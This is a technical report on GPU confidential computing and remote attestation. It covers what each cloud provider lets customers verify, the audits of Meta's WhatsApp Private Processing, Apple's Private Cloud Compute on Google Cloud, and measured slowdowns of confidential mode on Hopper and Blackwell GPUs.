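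Google, or an intruder who took over the virtual TPM, could forge a report of an approved VM that wasn't running, and a genuine GPU report would not expose the forgery. The G4 still protects against many lesser threats, such as a curious administrator who doesn't control the virtual TPM. But the customer has to trust Google, which an A3 with TDX is supposed to make unnecessary.

Customers may not notice that, according to Google's description of SEV, only the GPU half of the G4's attestation is hardware-signed. In Google's announcement, the head of Vertebrae, a startup that handles recordings of work discussions, said he chose the G4 because he needed "hardware-signed attestation" for both CPU and GPU. Apple's arrangement with Google, which a later section covers, instead combines Blackwell GPUs with TDX, a pairing that Google does not list among the machines it rents to the public.

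### How a tenant checks a Google machine

For the VM half of attestation, Google offers its own verifier, Google Cloud Attestation, "if your trust model allows it". For ordinary confidential VMs it works only with SEV, so G4 customers can use it but A3 customers can't. A3 customers either write their own verifier, as CENSUS did, or use Intel Trust Authority. Young and Lugani reported that Intel had started a free tier of that service when the A3 went on general sale.

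Google splits the GPU half into the driver and the device. For the driver, it recommends enabling Secure Boot when creating the VM, so that the VM loads only drivers signed by the Linux distribution. This partly makes up for NVIDIA's report not covering the kernel driver. But Secure Boot is optional, and a customer who forgets to enable it could pass the GPU check with a modified driver. Even when enabled, it would accept an old driver with a known flaw if its signature was still valid.

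Google publishes its own open-source version of NVIDIA's command-line tool for attesting the GPU. Like the original, it can run the whole check in the VM or save the evidence for the hospital's key server to verify elsewhere.

Google warns that GPU attestation sometimes fails because the measurement in record 9 does not match its reference value. Users can resolve this by stopping the VM completely and starting it again, but not by rebooting from inside the VM. Google says that it and NVIDIA are working on a fix.

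A healthy GPU can therefore fail the check. NVIDIA's reference files identify record 9 only by number, so the customer can't easily tell a harmless mismatch from an attack on the same component. Customers who see the failure often enough will learn to restart the machine and try again, which would help an attacker whose change disappears at restart.

The CPU half has also had problems. In July 2025 Google reported that remote attestation did not work on SEV-SNP and TDX machines running two recent Linux releases, and advised customers to go back to older releases. That October a firmware update changed the format of AMD's SEV-SNP reports, and Google warned that customers' own software for reading the reports might break. The Linux problem did not affect the images Google supplies for the A3, but both cases show that customers who run their own verifiers have to keep repairing them.

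### Intel and DigiCert as outside verifiers

One alternative for a customer who doesn't want Google to vouch for its own machines is Intel Trust Authority, which Google made generally available as a verifier for Confidential Space in June 2026. Intel then verifies the machine instead of Google, but Intel also makes the A3's CPU and still relies on NVIDIA's data to check the GPU.

The other is DigiCert, best known for issuing the certificates browsers use to recognize websites. It neither makes the chips nor runs the cloud. Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* reported in June 2026 that, after a year of work with Google, DigiCert would certify that systems and workloads on Google Cloud are authentic and unmodified. The two companies present this as an addition to Google's own attestation.

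The announcement does not explain what evidence DigiCert examines or who supplies the values DigiCert compares it with. If Google supplies both, DigiCert's signature would mostly confirm that Google's statements are consistent with each other. The announcement also does not mention GPUs, so nothing in it suggests that a customer could avoid relying on NVIDIA.

### What AWS attests

AWS rents out many NVIDIA GPUs but has no documented offer in which the GPU signs a report for the customer. Its equivalent is EC2 instance attestation, which it made generally available for its virtual machines on 23 September 2025, "including instances with AI chips and GPUs" (AWS, 2025).

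The customer builds a machine image, which AWS calls an Attestable AMI. When the machine starts, NitroTPM, AWS's virtual TPM, supplies signed evidence of what the machine loaded, and the customer compares this with the values expected from the image. According to AWS, the attestation covers software, drivers and boot processes. AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists machine types from the P5, which has H100s, to the P6 types, which have Blackwell GPUs.

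NVIDIA's report covers the GPU's identity and firmware but not the kernel driver, while AWS's covers the driver but doesn't prove which GPU is attached or what firmware it runs. For the GPU, the customer relies on AWS's statement that its Nitro system, the custom hardware and software underneath its virtual machines, gives AWS operators no way to access data on a customer's machine or GPU.

Microsoft and Google, at least on their SEV-SNP and TDX machines, let a chipmaker vouch for hardware that the cloud operates. AWS instead asks customers to trust its own design, which it has outsiders review. In a presentation, AWS (2026) listed NCC Group's independent 2023 review of Nitro's security claims and a new component whose isolation of virtual machines AWS had verified with formal mathematical methods. Such a review can find mistakes in the design, but it can't show customers that the machines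 they are renting follow it. The hospital could reasonably accept either approach, but an inspector who suspected AWS itself would learn less from AWS's evidence than from a GPU's signature.

AWS customers might still be able to get a signed report from the GPU through NVIDIA's newer attestation, which works outside confidential mode, but AWS does not describe this option in its explanation of attestation.

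### Other clouds and marketplaces

There is less public information about the remaining providers. In China, Alibaba Cloud has a token format for NVIDIA GPUs, which shows that it has built the verification side of attestation. The format doesn't specify which machines customers can rent, where they are or how many GPUs each one has, so the table omits Alibaba.

Some specialist GPU marketplaces leave the attestation check to the renter, who installs NVIDIA's attestation package and runs a script on the machine. Attestation arguably matters more there than on Azure, because the machine's owner may be a small company the renter has never heard of. The decentralized network described earlier grew out of the same problem.

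A second group of companies sells software that runs on the large clouds. Super Protocol runs a marketplace for AI models and data on Google's A3 machines, other clouds and customers' own servers. Its founder said in Google's announcement that companies could work together there "with no need for shared trust". Edgeless Systems and Opaque sell confidential AI software on Azure, and Anjuna sells it on Google Cloud. Customers of these companies may use attested GPUs without ever seeing an attestation report.

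### What is known about uptake

In these announcements, Microsoft and Google give no usage figures, such as the number of customers, confidential GPUs or attestation requests, so the only evidence of use is quotes from companies.

Hande's announcement for Azure quotes seven companies. OpenAI's head of security said his company had worked with Azure to "validate and test" confidential inference for Whisper, which is far from its largest model. Opaque, Edgeless and Cyborg all sell confidential-computing products, so they had a commercial interest in the machine's success. Cyborg was waiting for general availability before deploying its own service. F5 and ServiceNow described what the machines would allow them to do. None of the seven said it was already running a service for its own customers on the new GPUs.

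The seventh, the Royal Bank of Canada, had also appeared in Microsoft's March 2022 A100 announcement, as a satisfied user of Azure's confidential computing in general. In September 2024 the bank said it was looking forward to using the H100 machines, which suggests that at least one early and keen customer was still not using confidential GPUs two and a half years after Microsoft first offered them.

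Google's list for the A3 was Super Protocol, Anjuna and Modelyo, which again all sell cloud or confidential-computing services. Vertebrae, quoted in June 2026, is different because it uses the GPUs in a product for its own customers. Google wrote that it was expanding TDX to more regions because of growing demand, but it was referring to VMs without GPUs.

The terms themselves would have limited the use of attested GPUs. Customers had to find a particular machine type in a few locations, accept one GPU per VM and, on Google's A3, give the machine back within days. Ordinary H100 machines had none of these restrictions. Companies that train the largest models use thousands of GPUs at once, and the attested machines on general sale from either cloud could not have served them.

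Even a count of rented confidential GPUs would not show how many had been checked, because the tenant starts the check, keeps the result, and can skip it without affecting how the machine works. NVIDIA could probably best estimate how many have been checked, since even the local verifier contacts its services, but its count would miss customers who use Trust Outpost.

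## What did Apple and Meta add when they relied on attested GPUs?

In the consumer services that Apple and Meta have built on attested GPUs, the phone is the relying party. A cloud tenant can read an attestation report and decide whether to accept it, but someone summarizing a group chat will never see one, so the phone has to check the server by itself before it sends anything.

Meta's service came first. WhatsApp encrypts messages between its users' phones so that Meta cannot read them, but an AI model can't summarize text it can't read. Meta (2025) therefore introduced Private Processing, which sends the messages to confidential VMs in Meta's data centers. The VMs run on AMD processors with SEV-SNP, and the models run on H100s in confidential mode. Meta writes the software and operates the machines, so the design has to keep out Meta's own engineers as well as other attackers.

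Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run AI features on servers with its own chips in its own data centers. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026), Apple announced on 8 June that it would also use Google Cloud. The new machines combine Intel CPUs that support TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Titan, a security chip Google designs for its servers. Apple writes in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it extended the system for its most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning.

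### How a WhatsApp phone checks the server

Two security companies, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, audited Private Processing for Meta in the first half of 2025, with access to its source code. For Trail of Bits, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, traced the route from the phone to the models. For NCC Group, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, explained the cryptography. With the fixes that Meta made during the audits, a request goes like this:

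1. The phone gets a token from Meta that allows a limited number of requests without identifying the user. It sends its request through a relay run by Fastly, a network company, which removes the phone's internet address.
2. The request reaches a front server called the Orchestrator, a confidential VM without a GPU. Software in the VM generated a key pair when it started.
3. The CPU signs a report containing the VM's measurement, a hash of the VM's public key and a random number that the phone chose for this connection.
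4. The phone follows the certificates up to AMD's root key, which it has stored in the app. It requires a minimum firmware version and checks the key and the random number.
5. The phone also requires proof that Cloudflare, another network company, has signed the measurement.
6. If any check fails, the phone closes the connection. Otherwise it sends the messages, encrypted so that only the VM can read them.
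7. The Orchestrator checks the machines with GPUs in much the same way before it forwards the messages to them.

The phone never receives a GPU's attestation report. It relies on the Orchestrator to check the GPU machines, and it trusts the Orchestrator because AMD's hardware signed the Orchestrator's own report.

Step 3 originally had no random number. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that, without one, an attacker who broke into one server once could have saved its report and keys, then set up a fake server anywhere and collected users' messages. A later section covers a separate flaw that let attackers divert such connections.

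### A public record of the software

Plain attestation gives the phone a hash of the server's software, but the phone can't tell from the hash whether that software is safe. A company that rents a GPU can build its own VM image, so it knows which hash to expect. A WhatsApp user has to rely on Meta to say which hash is right, even though the system is supposed to keep Meta out. Storing the expected hash in the app would not help much, because the hash changes with every server update.

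Meta instead submits the hash of each release to Cloudflare, which signs it and lists it publicly, and Meta publishes the VM images for researchers to examine. Meta could still write a malicious release that the phone would accept, but it would have to leave a public trace. The signatures also expire, after three weeks for VM images, so Meta cannot keep running an old release with known security holes indefinitely.

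A log like this is convincing only if nobody can rewrite it. The usual method chains the entries with hashes, much as the GPU's measurement registers do, so two people with the same latest value know they have seen the same history. Hess and colleagues found that Meta's log had no such chain. Cloudflare signed each version separately, so it could have shown two researchers different hashes for the same date. Bakos Lang and colleagues objected that Meta's documents used the terms of append-only logs to describe a set of signed files. Meta did not fix this, replying that an attack would need two companies to collude and that future versions would let outsiders verify the log cryptographically.

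Researchers also could not rebuild the VM images from source code and confirm that the hashes matched. Meta has since published more of the code and tightened its control over the components it uses, but Hess and colleagues still considered the problem only partly resolved. Meta shows the models' weights and standing instructions only to reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

The hash also covers only what the VM measures. Trail of Bits found that the VM loaded a configuration file after taking its measurement, and that a Meta engineer could have used the file to run malicious code inside the VM. The phone would still have received a correct report and an approved hash. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of values from that file. The measurement now also includes a description of the machine's hardware, which a malicious host could previously have forged.

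Apple says it will publish all the software that runs Private Cloud Compute on Google's machines, and its devices accept only software that Apple has signed. An ordinary confidential VM's report leaves out the host, although a hostile host may be able to exploit side channels. Apple counts the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted system and includes them in what it attests and publishes. Google says it built an open-source version of the host software with Apple for this purpose (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). Customers who rent Google's public machines have no comparable way to inspect the host.

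### Which machines belong to the fleet?

A certificate from NVIDIA, Intel or AMD shows that a chip is genuine, but not who has it. A genuine chip in an attacker's laboratory can sign a report as valid as one from a guarded data center.

According to Hess and colleagues, anyone could download signing keys that researchers had extracted from compromised AMD processors, and AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for those chips. Bakos Lang and colleagues add that AMD could not revoke an individual CPU's certificate. The WhatsApp app did not check which chip had signed the attestation, so an engineer at Meta could have used one of these keys to pose as the Orchestrator.

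Meta responded by publishing a hash of the certificate of every CPU in the service, again through Cloudflare. It also records each machine's identity when the machine first joins, so it should notice if someone later swaps in a processor with a stolen key. An auditor could search the published list for keys known to be compromised. But Meta can't show that a processor was sound when it joined, and Hess and colleagues rated this fix as partial too. They had recommended locked enclosures, tamper-evident seals and a documented history for each processor.

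Apple's ledger addresses the same gap for machines that another company operates. It lists all the Google Cloud hardware in Private Cloud Compute, and Apple describes it as append-only and cryptographically verifiable. Even a genuine chip doesn't belong in the service if it isn't on the list. Apple says the ledger is meant to guard against supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with a machine or swaps it before it reaches the data center. Meta's list covers CPU certificates, while Apple's covers the whole machine, presumably including the GPUs.

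Apple does not explain which identifiers the ledger contains, who compares them with the reports, or whether the public can read it. Like Meta's list, the ledger depends on each machine being checked honestly when it joins. Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) covers its controls over that stage, and Ernst & Young examined them, but the period covered ended on 30 April 2026, before Apple announced the move to Google.

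Even with a complete list, an attacker may eventually break into one machine on it, and attestation doesn't stop an operator from sending a particular person's requests to that machine. Fastly's relay prevents this at Meta by hiding whose requests are whose, so Meta can't pick out one user's. Apple also lists "non-targetability" among its core requirements. Meta's version assumes that Fastly and Meta don't cooperate against users. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that Fastly's contract is with Meta, so users are protected mostly by the damage to Fastly's reputation if anyone discovered such cooperation.

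### Two roots of trust

In plain vendor attestation, each report depends on a single manufacturer, so an attacker with one stolen signing key can forge it. Apple requires attestation to use at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak users' data if compromised.

If Intel's TDX and Google's Titan both attest to the software on a machine, an attacker would have to defeat both. Someone with a stolen Intel key could forge the TDX report, but Titan's evidence would not match it.

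InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes the system as three layers of hardware trust, from NVIDIA, Intel and Google. Three layers alone would not satisfy Apple's rule, because if NVIDIA vouched only for the GPU and Intel only for the VM, one stolen key would be enough to fake one of them. To meet the rule, two vendors have to vouch for the same component. Apple hasn't published which vendors cover which parts. The GPU's firmware is the hardest case because NVIDIA both certifies the chip and publishes the reference values.

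How much the second root adds also depends on who is attacking. It is a real obstacle to an outsider or a corrupt Intel employee. But Google designs Titan and physically controls the machines, so if Google were the attacker, Titan's evidence would provide little assurance. The phone would again depend on Intel and NVIDIA, as any tenant of a confidential VM does.

Meta has no second root for its processors, so a stolen AMD key would undermine the phone's whole check.

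### Meta's missing GPU check

According to Meta's design documents, the GPU machines would collect attestation reports from their H100s and the Orchestrator would verify them. When Hess and colleagues examined the system in February 2025, it neither generated nor verified any reports. The VMs switched the GPUs into confidential mode without checking that this had worked.

The auditors rated the omission as high severity. In their example, a Meta engineer plugs in a device that imitates an H100 in confidential mode. The device records the data it receives, then passes the work to a real GPU with confidential mode off. Every check on the user's phone would have passed, because the phone receives only the Orchestrator's report.

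Meta fixed this before launch. The VM now runs NVIDIA's nvTrust software to check the GPUs and switches before it starts the main service. Hess and colleagues had recommended putting the expected values in the Orchestrator, but Meta built NVIDIA's reference files into the VM image. This is reasonable because the CPU's measurement then covers both the files and the program that uses them, and the service can compare measurements without contacting NVIDIA's RIM service. However, Meta has to build a new image whenever it wants to accept a new driver or VBIOS release.

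The fix did not include revocation checks, so Meta's machines would have continued to accept a chip even if NVIDIA had withdrawn its trust in it. Meta told the auditors that it planned to add these checks and a way to update the reference files while the service was running. Bakos Lang and colleagues also reported that GPU revocation was not yet working. They considered revocation the main defense if someone found a flaw in the GPU's firmware.

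Their account of the GPU check differs from the one in Trail of Bits' report. They say NVIDIA's software ultimately relies on NVIDIA's cloud services and uses a local cache to reduce calls to them. The two teams may have seen different stages of the work. Neither examined NVIDIA's firmware or services, so even with full access to Meta's code, they had to trust NVIDIA's part of the evidence.

In all, Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them high-severity. Meta resolved 16, partly resolved four, and left eight minor ones open with written explanations. NCC Group found 21, of which Meta fixed 16. These audits are the best public evidence about either service because they show what attestation looked like in working code. Meta's detailed design had looked sound on paper before the audits began.

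### How much of Apple's design was running in 2026?

No comparable audit of Apple's Google Cloud machines has been published, so most of what is known comes from the companies that built them. NVIDIA said in June that Private Cloud Compute was already using its GPUs for NVIDIA's form of confidential inference. Apple uses the present tense to describe the ledger, the two-roots rule, and several measures that limit the damage from bugs in approved programs, which attestation can't detect. A separate process handles incoming network data, the software that runs the models restarts often, and a separate confidential VM holds the keys.

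Apple promised to publish the software, provide research tools and give researchers access to live machines through its bug bounty program. It planned to update its security guide with the technical details later in 2026. Apple also wrote that the service would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview. It did not list the missing protections, so a user in June could not have known whether, for example, the two-roots rule already applied to every component.

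The June announcements show that the GPUs were in use and that Apple had a schedule, but not whether Apple had kept to it as of late 2026. The updated guide, or a researcher's examination of the published software, would be better evidence.

Apple has opened Private Cloud Compute to outsiders before. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools it had already released for inspecting the version that runs on its own chips. In August 2026, a researcher earned $150,000 for finding a flaw in the system, according to *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026), though that alone is not evidence of a weakness in the Google machines.

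### Attestation at consumer scale

In Meta's system, the phone carries out attestation without involving its user. Each connection has its own random number, so the CPU has to sign a new report every time. The GPU check happens only once, before the VM starts its main service, so a user's request may depend on a GPU report that dates from when the VM last started.

An automatic check also leaves no room for judgment. A tenant on Google Cloud who sees the known mismatch in record 9 can restart the machine and try again. If the same fault appeared in a service that refuses to start with a failed GPU, the operator would lose capacity until it restarted the machine or loosened the rule. Anyone planning to attest GPUs on a large scale would find it useful to know how often this happens.

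Neither the companies' announcements nor the audits of Meta's service give that number, the size of each fleet, the number of GPUs in it or the number of checks per day. Apple claims that its system can operate at "global scale", but gives no supporting figures.

Outsiders might be able to roughly estimate the size of Meta's fleet from its public log, which contains a hash of each CPU's certificate. But a CPU gets a new certificate when its firmware changes, so counting the entries would overstate the number of machines. The log also would not show how many GPUs each machine had.

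## What does confidential mode cost, and how many GPUs can it cover?

Confidential mode can reduce a language model's speed by almost nothing or by more than a third, depending mostly on the software. By 2026, one confidential VM could use up to eight GPUs with encrypted links between them. NVIDIA had announced the same protection for a rack of 72 GPUs, but it was still barely available to customers.

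### Where the slowdown comes from

Computation inside the GPU runs at nearly full speed in confidential mode. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, ran a large matrix multiplication on a B300, a Blackwell data-center GPU, with the mode on and off, and the speeds differed by 0.2 percent. A chain of 96,000 multiplications took 7,038 milliseconds with the mode on and 7,029 with it off. This fits the design, which leaves data inside the GPU's package unencrypted. A test that mostly moved data around the GPU's memory ran about 9 percent slower with the mode on.

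Copies between the CPU and the GPU slow down far more, because every copy goes through encryption and the bounce buffer. The B300 received data at 55 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with the mode off and 11 GB/s with it on. An H200, from the previous generation, dropped to 10 GB/s, so the newer chip was barely faster. Programmers usually have the GPU overlap several copies, but Yin and Wang found that in confidential mode, copies from the same session with the GPU run one at a time. Spreading the work over several sessions recovered 60 to 70 percent of the normal speed.

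Commands also take longer. A program makes a GPU compute by launching small pieces of code on it, often thousands of times a second. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai found that a launch on a B200 took 3.45 microseconds (µs) normally and 15.7 µs in confidential mode. They attribute the extra 12 µs to the encrypted path that carries commands to the GSP. With eight GPUs in the VM, the figure rose to about 31 µs.

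On Blackwell, GPUs that share a VM also encrypt the data they exchange over NVLink. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, this reduced the bandwidth of large transfers by 11 to 18 percent and increased the time for a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 µs. The paper lists a 10 percent loss for all-reduce, the operation in which GPUs add up their partial results, but the drop it reports, from 185 to 156 GB/s, is about 16 percent.

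### What the H100 studies found

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and are unrelated to attestation tokens. Most studies compare how many tokens a GPU produces per second with confidential mode on and off.

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, ran three models on an H100 and an H200 with vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. When the H100 answered one request at a time, confidential mode slowed a model of 8 billion weights by 6.9 percent, one of 14 billion by 4.6 percent, and one of 70 billion by no measurable amount. A larger model keeps the GPU busy for longer between data copies, so the copies matter less. But the largest model produced only about 2.5 tokens a second, below the 6 that Zhu and colleagues consider necessary for comfortable reading, so its result is a poor guide to how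 a faster service would perform. With the two smaller models, the wait for the first token grew by 18 to 26 percent across the two GPUs.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports a similar loss of 4 to 8 percent on H100s, which shrank with more simultaneous requests and longer inputs. It also reports that throughput fell by less than 10 percent when Llama 2 models ran entirely on CPUs with a TEE.

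Confidential mode slows a service much more when it keeps switching between models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 with three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, only one of which could be loaded at a time. Over 20-minute runs, the machine handled 45 to 70 percent more requests with confidential mode off. When each request had a 40-second limit, the machine met it 70 percent of the time with confidential mode off and 50 percent with it on. Once a model was on the GPU, it processed requests equally fast in both modes. Nearly all of the difference came from loading new weights through the slow encrypted path.

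### One step of a language model

Asad and Grunseid tested eight B200s in a server with Intel TDX. They ran each task twice on the same machine and disks, changing only whether the GPUs were in confidential mode and whether the VM was confidential. Confidential.ai sells confidential computing services, so it benefits if customers believe the performance loss is small. The study is still useful because Asad and Grunseid traced the losses to particular causes and published the bad results along with the good ones.

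The clearest experiment imitates one step of a model that is answering eight requests at once and adds one token to each answer. The imitation model has 36 layers with five matrix multiplications each, plus a final multiplication that scores the possible next tokens, for a total of about 181 launches.

| | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| CPU launches each multiplication separately | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs |
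| CPU launches the whole step as one batch | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs |

With separate launches, confidential mode makes the step 2.4 times as long. In the batched version, the program records the whole sequence in advance as what NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, and the CPU starts it with a single command. The GPU does the same arithmetic, but confidential mode adds only 89 µs, or under 4 percent, instead of 3,714 µs. The batched version in confidential mode even finishes slightly sooner than separate launches without it.

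At 12 µs each, 181 launches add about 2,200 µs, roughly 60 percent of the extra time in the top row. The authors call 12 µs a floor, and the remaining 1,500 µs suggests that launches in a long sequence take longer than isolated ones.

Real software rarely batches a whole step. Asad and Grunseid found that vLLM splits each step into about 185 launches even with batching turned on. On one B200, confidential mode cut vLLM's output from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second, adding 2.28 milliseconds to each step. That is close to the 2.22 milliseconds that 185 launches would add at 12 µs each. This is a consistency check rather than the successful prediction they present it as, because they worked backward from the measured slowdown.

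### Why results range from 1 to 40 percent

Another large loss occurs when the GPU sends its latest tokens back to the CPU. Serving software normally prepares the next step during this copy, but in confidential mode the copy blocks the program until it finishes, so the GPU sits idle. With SGLang, another open-source serving program, Asad and Grunseid saw one GPU's utilization drop from 74 to 57 percent and its output fall by 39 percent. Moving the copy to a separate thread let the main program continue and removed nearly all of the loss.

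The three sets of Blackwell results from 2026 differ widely:

| Measured by | GPUs and model | Software | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen3-8B | Stock SGLang | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen2.5-72B | Patched SGLang | About 1% typically, 6.5% at worst |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | Patched SGLang | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | Patched SGLang | About 3% |
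| Yin and Wang | One B300, several models | Stock vLLM | 13–27% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300, Qwen3.6-27B | vLLM with overlapping turned off | 9% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, Qwen3.5-397B | Patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |

Asad and Grunseid's main result, a loss of 1 to 3 percent, was measured in a favorable case, with eight GPUs, prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. When they shortened the answers to 256 tokens, the loss rose to 14 percent. The GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while reading the prompt, and when the answer is short, that overhead makes up a larger share of the total time. A service that summarizes group chats would often be closer to the 14 percent case.

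Yin and Wang's 9 percent is the gap between a protected GPU and the fastest unprotected setup. If both GPUs run with overlapping turned off, the gap is about 1 percent, but no operator without confidential mode would choose that slower setting. When Yin and Wang moved the copy to a separate thread, a gap of 8 to 15 percent remained. Their model was smaller than the 72-billion-weight model in Asad and Grunseid's patched single-GPU test, and they sent it more requests at once. A fixed delay takes up a larger share of the time when many short steps follow each other quickly, which may explain why the two results differ.

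NVIDIA's figures fall between the two. The company advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but its worst result was a 7.5 percent loss, with 128 simultaneous requests. NVIDIA says it also measured the wait for the first token, where Zhu and colleagues had found the largest delays, but its results table gives only throughput and the time per later token.

All three groups have something to sell. NVIDIA makes the chips, and Yin and Wang work for Phala, which offers confidential cloud computing. Yin also co-wrote the 2024 study. Yin and Wang ran most of their tests only once because they had the B300 server for a limited time. It is reasonable to expect a loss of 1 to 10 percent when a service's operator has tuned the software, and a much larger loss when a customer installs stock software.

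The loss may also be larger on faster chips. The same workload lost about 10 percent on the RTX PRO 6000, a slower Blackwell GPU, and about 26 percent on the B300. A faster GPU finishes its computing sooner, but the encrypted path takes about as long as on a slower one.

Confidential mode uses few other GPU resources. On a B200, it reserves 700 MB of the more than 180 GB of memory, and it doesn't raise power consumption. A confidential GPU often draws less power because it spends more time waiting.

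### What training costs

Training depends more on the links between GPUs because they must exchange data constantly. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, tried to estimate the overhead of confidential mode before NVIDIA had released a driver for several confidential GPUs in one VM. They wrote their own encryption code and ran it on ordinary GPUs. In the method they studied, each GPU trains a copy of the model on different data, and the GPUs pass their updates around a ring until every copy has the sum.

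If *n* GPUs do this *k* times per training step, each GPU has to encrypt or decrypt data

4 × *k* × (*n* − 1)

times. A small image model with *k* = 5 needs 60 such operations on four GPUs. GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019, has *k* = 142 and needs 1,704. On four GPUs, training steps took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. When the researchers grouped the updates into fewer, larger transfers, the figure for GPT-2-XL fell to about 3.

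The estimate was far too pessimistic for Blackwell, whose NVLink hardware does the encryption. Asad and Grunseid found that with eight B200s in confidential mode, training steps for a model with 41 billion weights took 13 percent longer, 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95. Steps took 11 percent longer for a second model of similar size, which activates only part of its weights for each token. They summarize the slowdown as 10 to 13 percent, but that range omits another of their results. When the first model used a more compact number format, confidential mode made its training steps 24 percent longer.

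### How long attestation takes

None of these figures includes attestation. NVIDIA describes it as "typically a one-time startup event" that adds no delay to individual requests. Asad and Grunseid didn't time attestation or the startup of the confidential VM.

Few timings have been published. On its help page, one GPU marketplace estimates that the first check with NVIDIA's software takes 45 to 60 seconds, including downloading the reference files, and that later checks take 30 to 45 seconds. Collecting the evidence from the GPUs takes 20 to 30 seconds of that time. Actual times depend on the connection to NVIDIA's servers.

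Loading the model can take longer than the check. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, onto a confidential GPU with vLLM's standard loader. They reduced this to 8.4 seconds by sending the weights through several sessions opened in advance.

A customer could repeat attestation without losing much GPU time. In its release notes, NVIDIA (2025) recommends attesting regularly, and the marketplace says the check can run while the GPUs are working. Even if the GPUs had to stop for 45 seconds every hour, they would lose 1.25 percent of their time.

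### From one GPU to eight

As of August 2025, NVIDIA allowed only one GPU per VM in full confidential mode, on both Hopper and the B200, and called the limit temporary. Several of these VMs could share a server, but their GPUs could not be used together for a model too large for one GPU.

For Hopper, NVIDIA also offered a separate setting called Protected PCIe, which gives one confidential VM a whole server with eight H100s or H200s and four NVSwitches. The GPUs still encrypt their traffic with the CPU, and NVIDIA extended attestation to cover the switches, but the GPUs send data to each other over NVLink unencrypted. Encrypting that data on Hopper would have meant routing it through the units that copy data, which NVIDIA says could slow some workloads. NVIDIA therefore changed the threat model to treat NVLink as trusted.

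That concession matters because the operator has physical access to the server. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a reply confirmed that a physical attack could expose the data on these links, but added that the equipment to decode NVLink traffic is probably hard to obtain because the technology is proprietary. Protected PCIe also cannot replace its encryption keys while the VM is running, so a customer who wants new keys has to shut down the VM and start it again. NVIDIA warns that an attacker could collect encrypted traffic and try to break it.

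Blackwell removes the main weakness by encrypting NVLink for up to eight B200s or B300s in one confidential VM, but the generally available confidential machines from Azure and Google still have only one GPU. According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the link has its own encryption hardware that runs at or near full speed. Asad and Grunseid lost 11 to 18 percent, which suggests that this claim is optimistic.

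Yin and Wang examined how a B300 server divides its GPUs among customers, which it can do in groups of one, two, four or eight. Two GPUs inside one confidential VM exchanged data at 510 GB/s, about 45 times the speed of the encrypted path to the CPU. Two VMs with two GPUs each ran side by side, and each could see only its own pair. A software bug on the host kept the researchers from testing computation on all eight GPUs, but Asad and Grunseid successfully ran eight B200s together.

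The customer still can't check how the GPUs are connected. A host program called Fabric Manager sets up the switches and controls where NVLink traffic can go. Yin and Wang found that the attestation evidence doesn't cover this program or the routes it sets. Encryption should keep misdirected traffic unreadable, so the gap probably matters less to a hospital protecting its scans than to someone who wants to know which GPUs are working together.

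### Racks of 72 GPUs

NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, extends the protection from a server to a rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs and 36 NVIDIA CPUs and, according to VentureBeat, encrypts every connection among them, including NVLink. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale TEE, which implies that its Blackwell racks lacked rack-wide protection.

NVIDIA announced the rack in January 2026. In June, GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* reported that eleven cloud companies, including Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and IBM Cloud, were "adopting" NVIDIA's confidential computing, which could mean anything from a plan to a working service. Microsoft's offer for the rack was still a preview in November. NVIDIA's descriptions don't include a measured overhead for confidential mode on the rack, so NVIDIA's claims about the rack are harder to judge than those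 for eight GPUs.

### Training across many servers

The largest training runs are spread over many servers or racks, which exchange data over a network. Normally the network card reads and writes GPU memory directly, which NVIDIA calls GPUDirect RDMA. This doesn't work in confidential mode because the network card is outside the trusted zone. NVIDIA listed GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential mode in August 2025, and Asad and Grunseid reported in June 2026 that it still didn't work.

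The data therefore has to leave the GPU through the bounce buffer and enter the confidential VM's memory. The VM encrypts it again and sends it across the network to another VM, which passes it to its own GPU in the same way. Lee and colleagues expected the CPU's encryption to become the main bottleneck once a training run needed more than one server.

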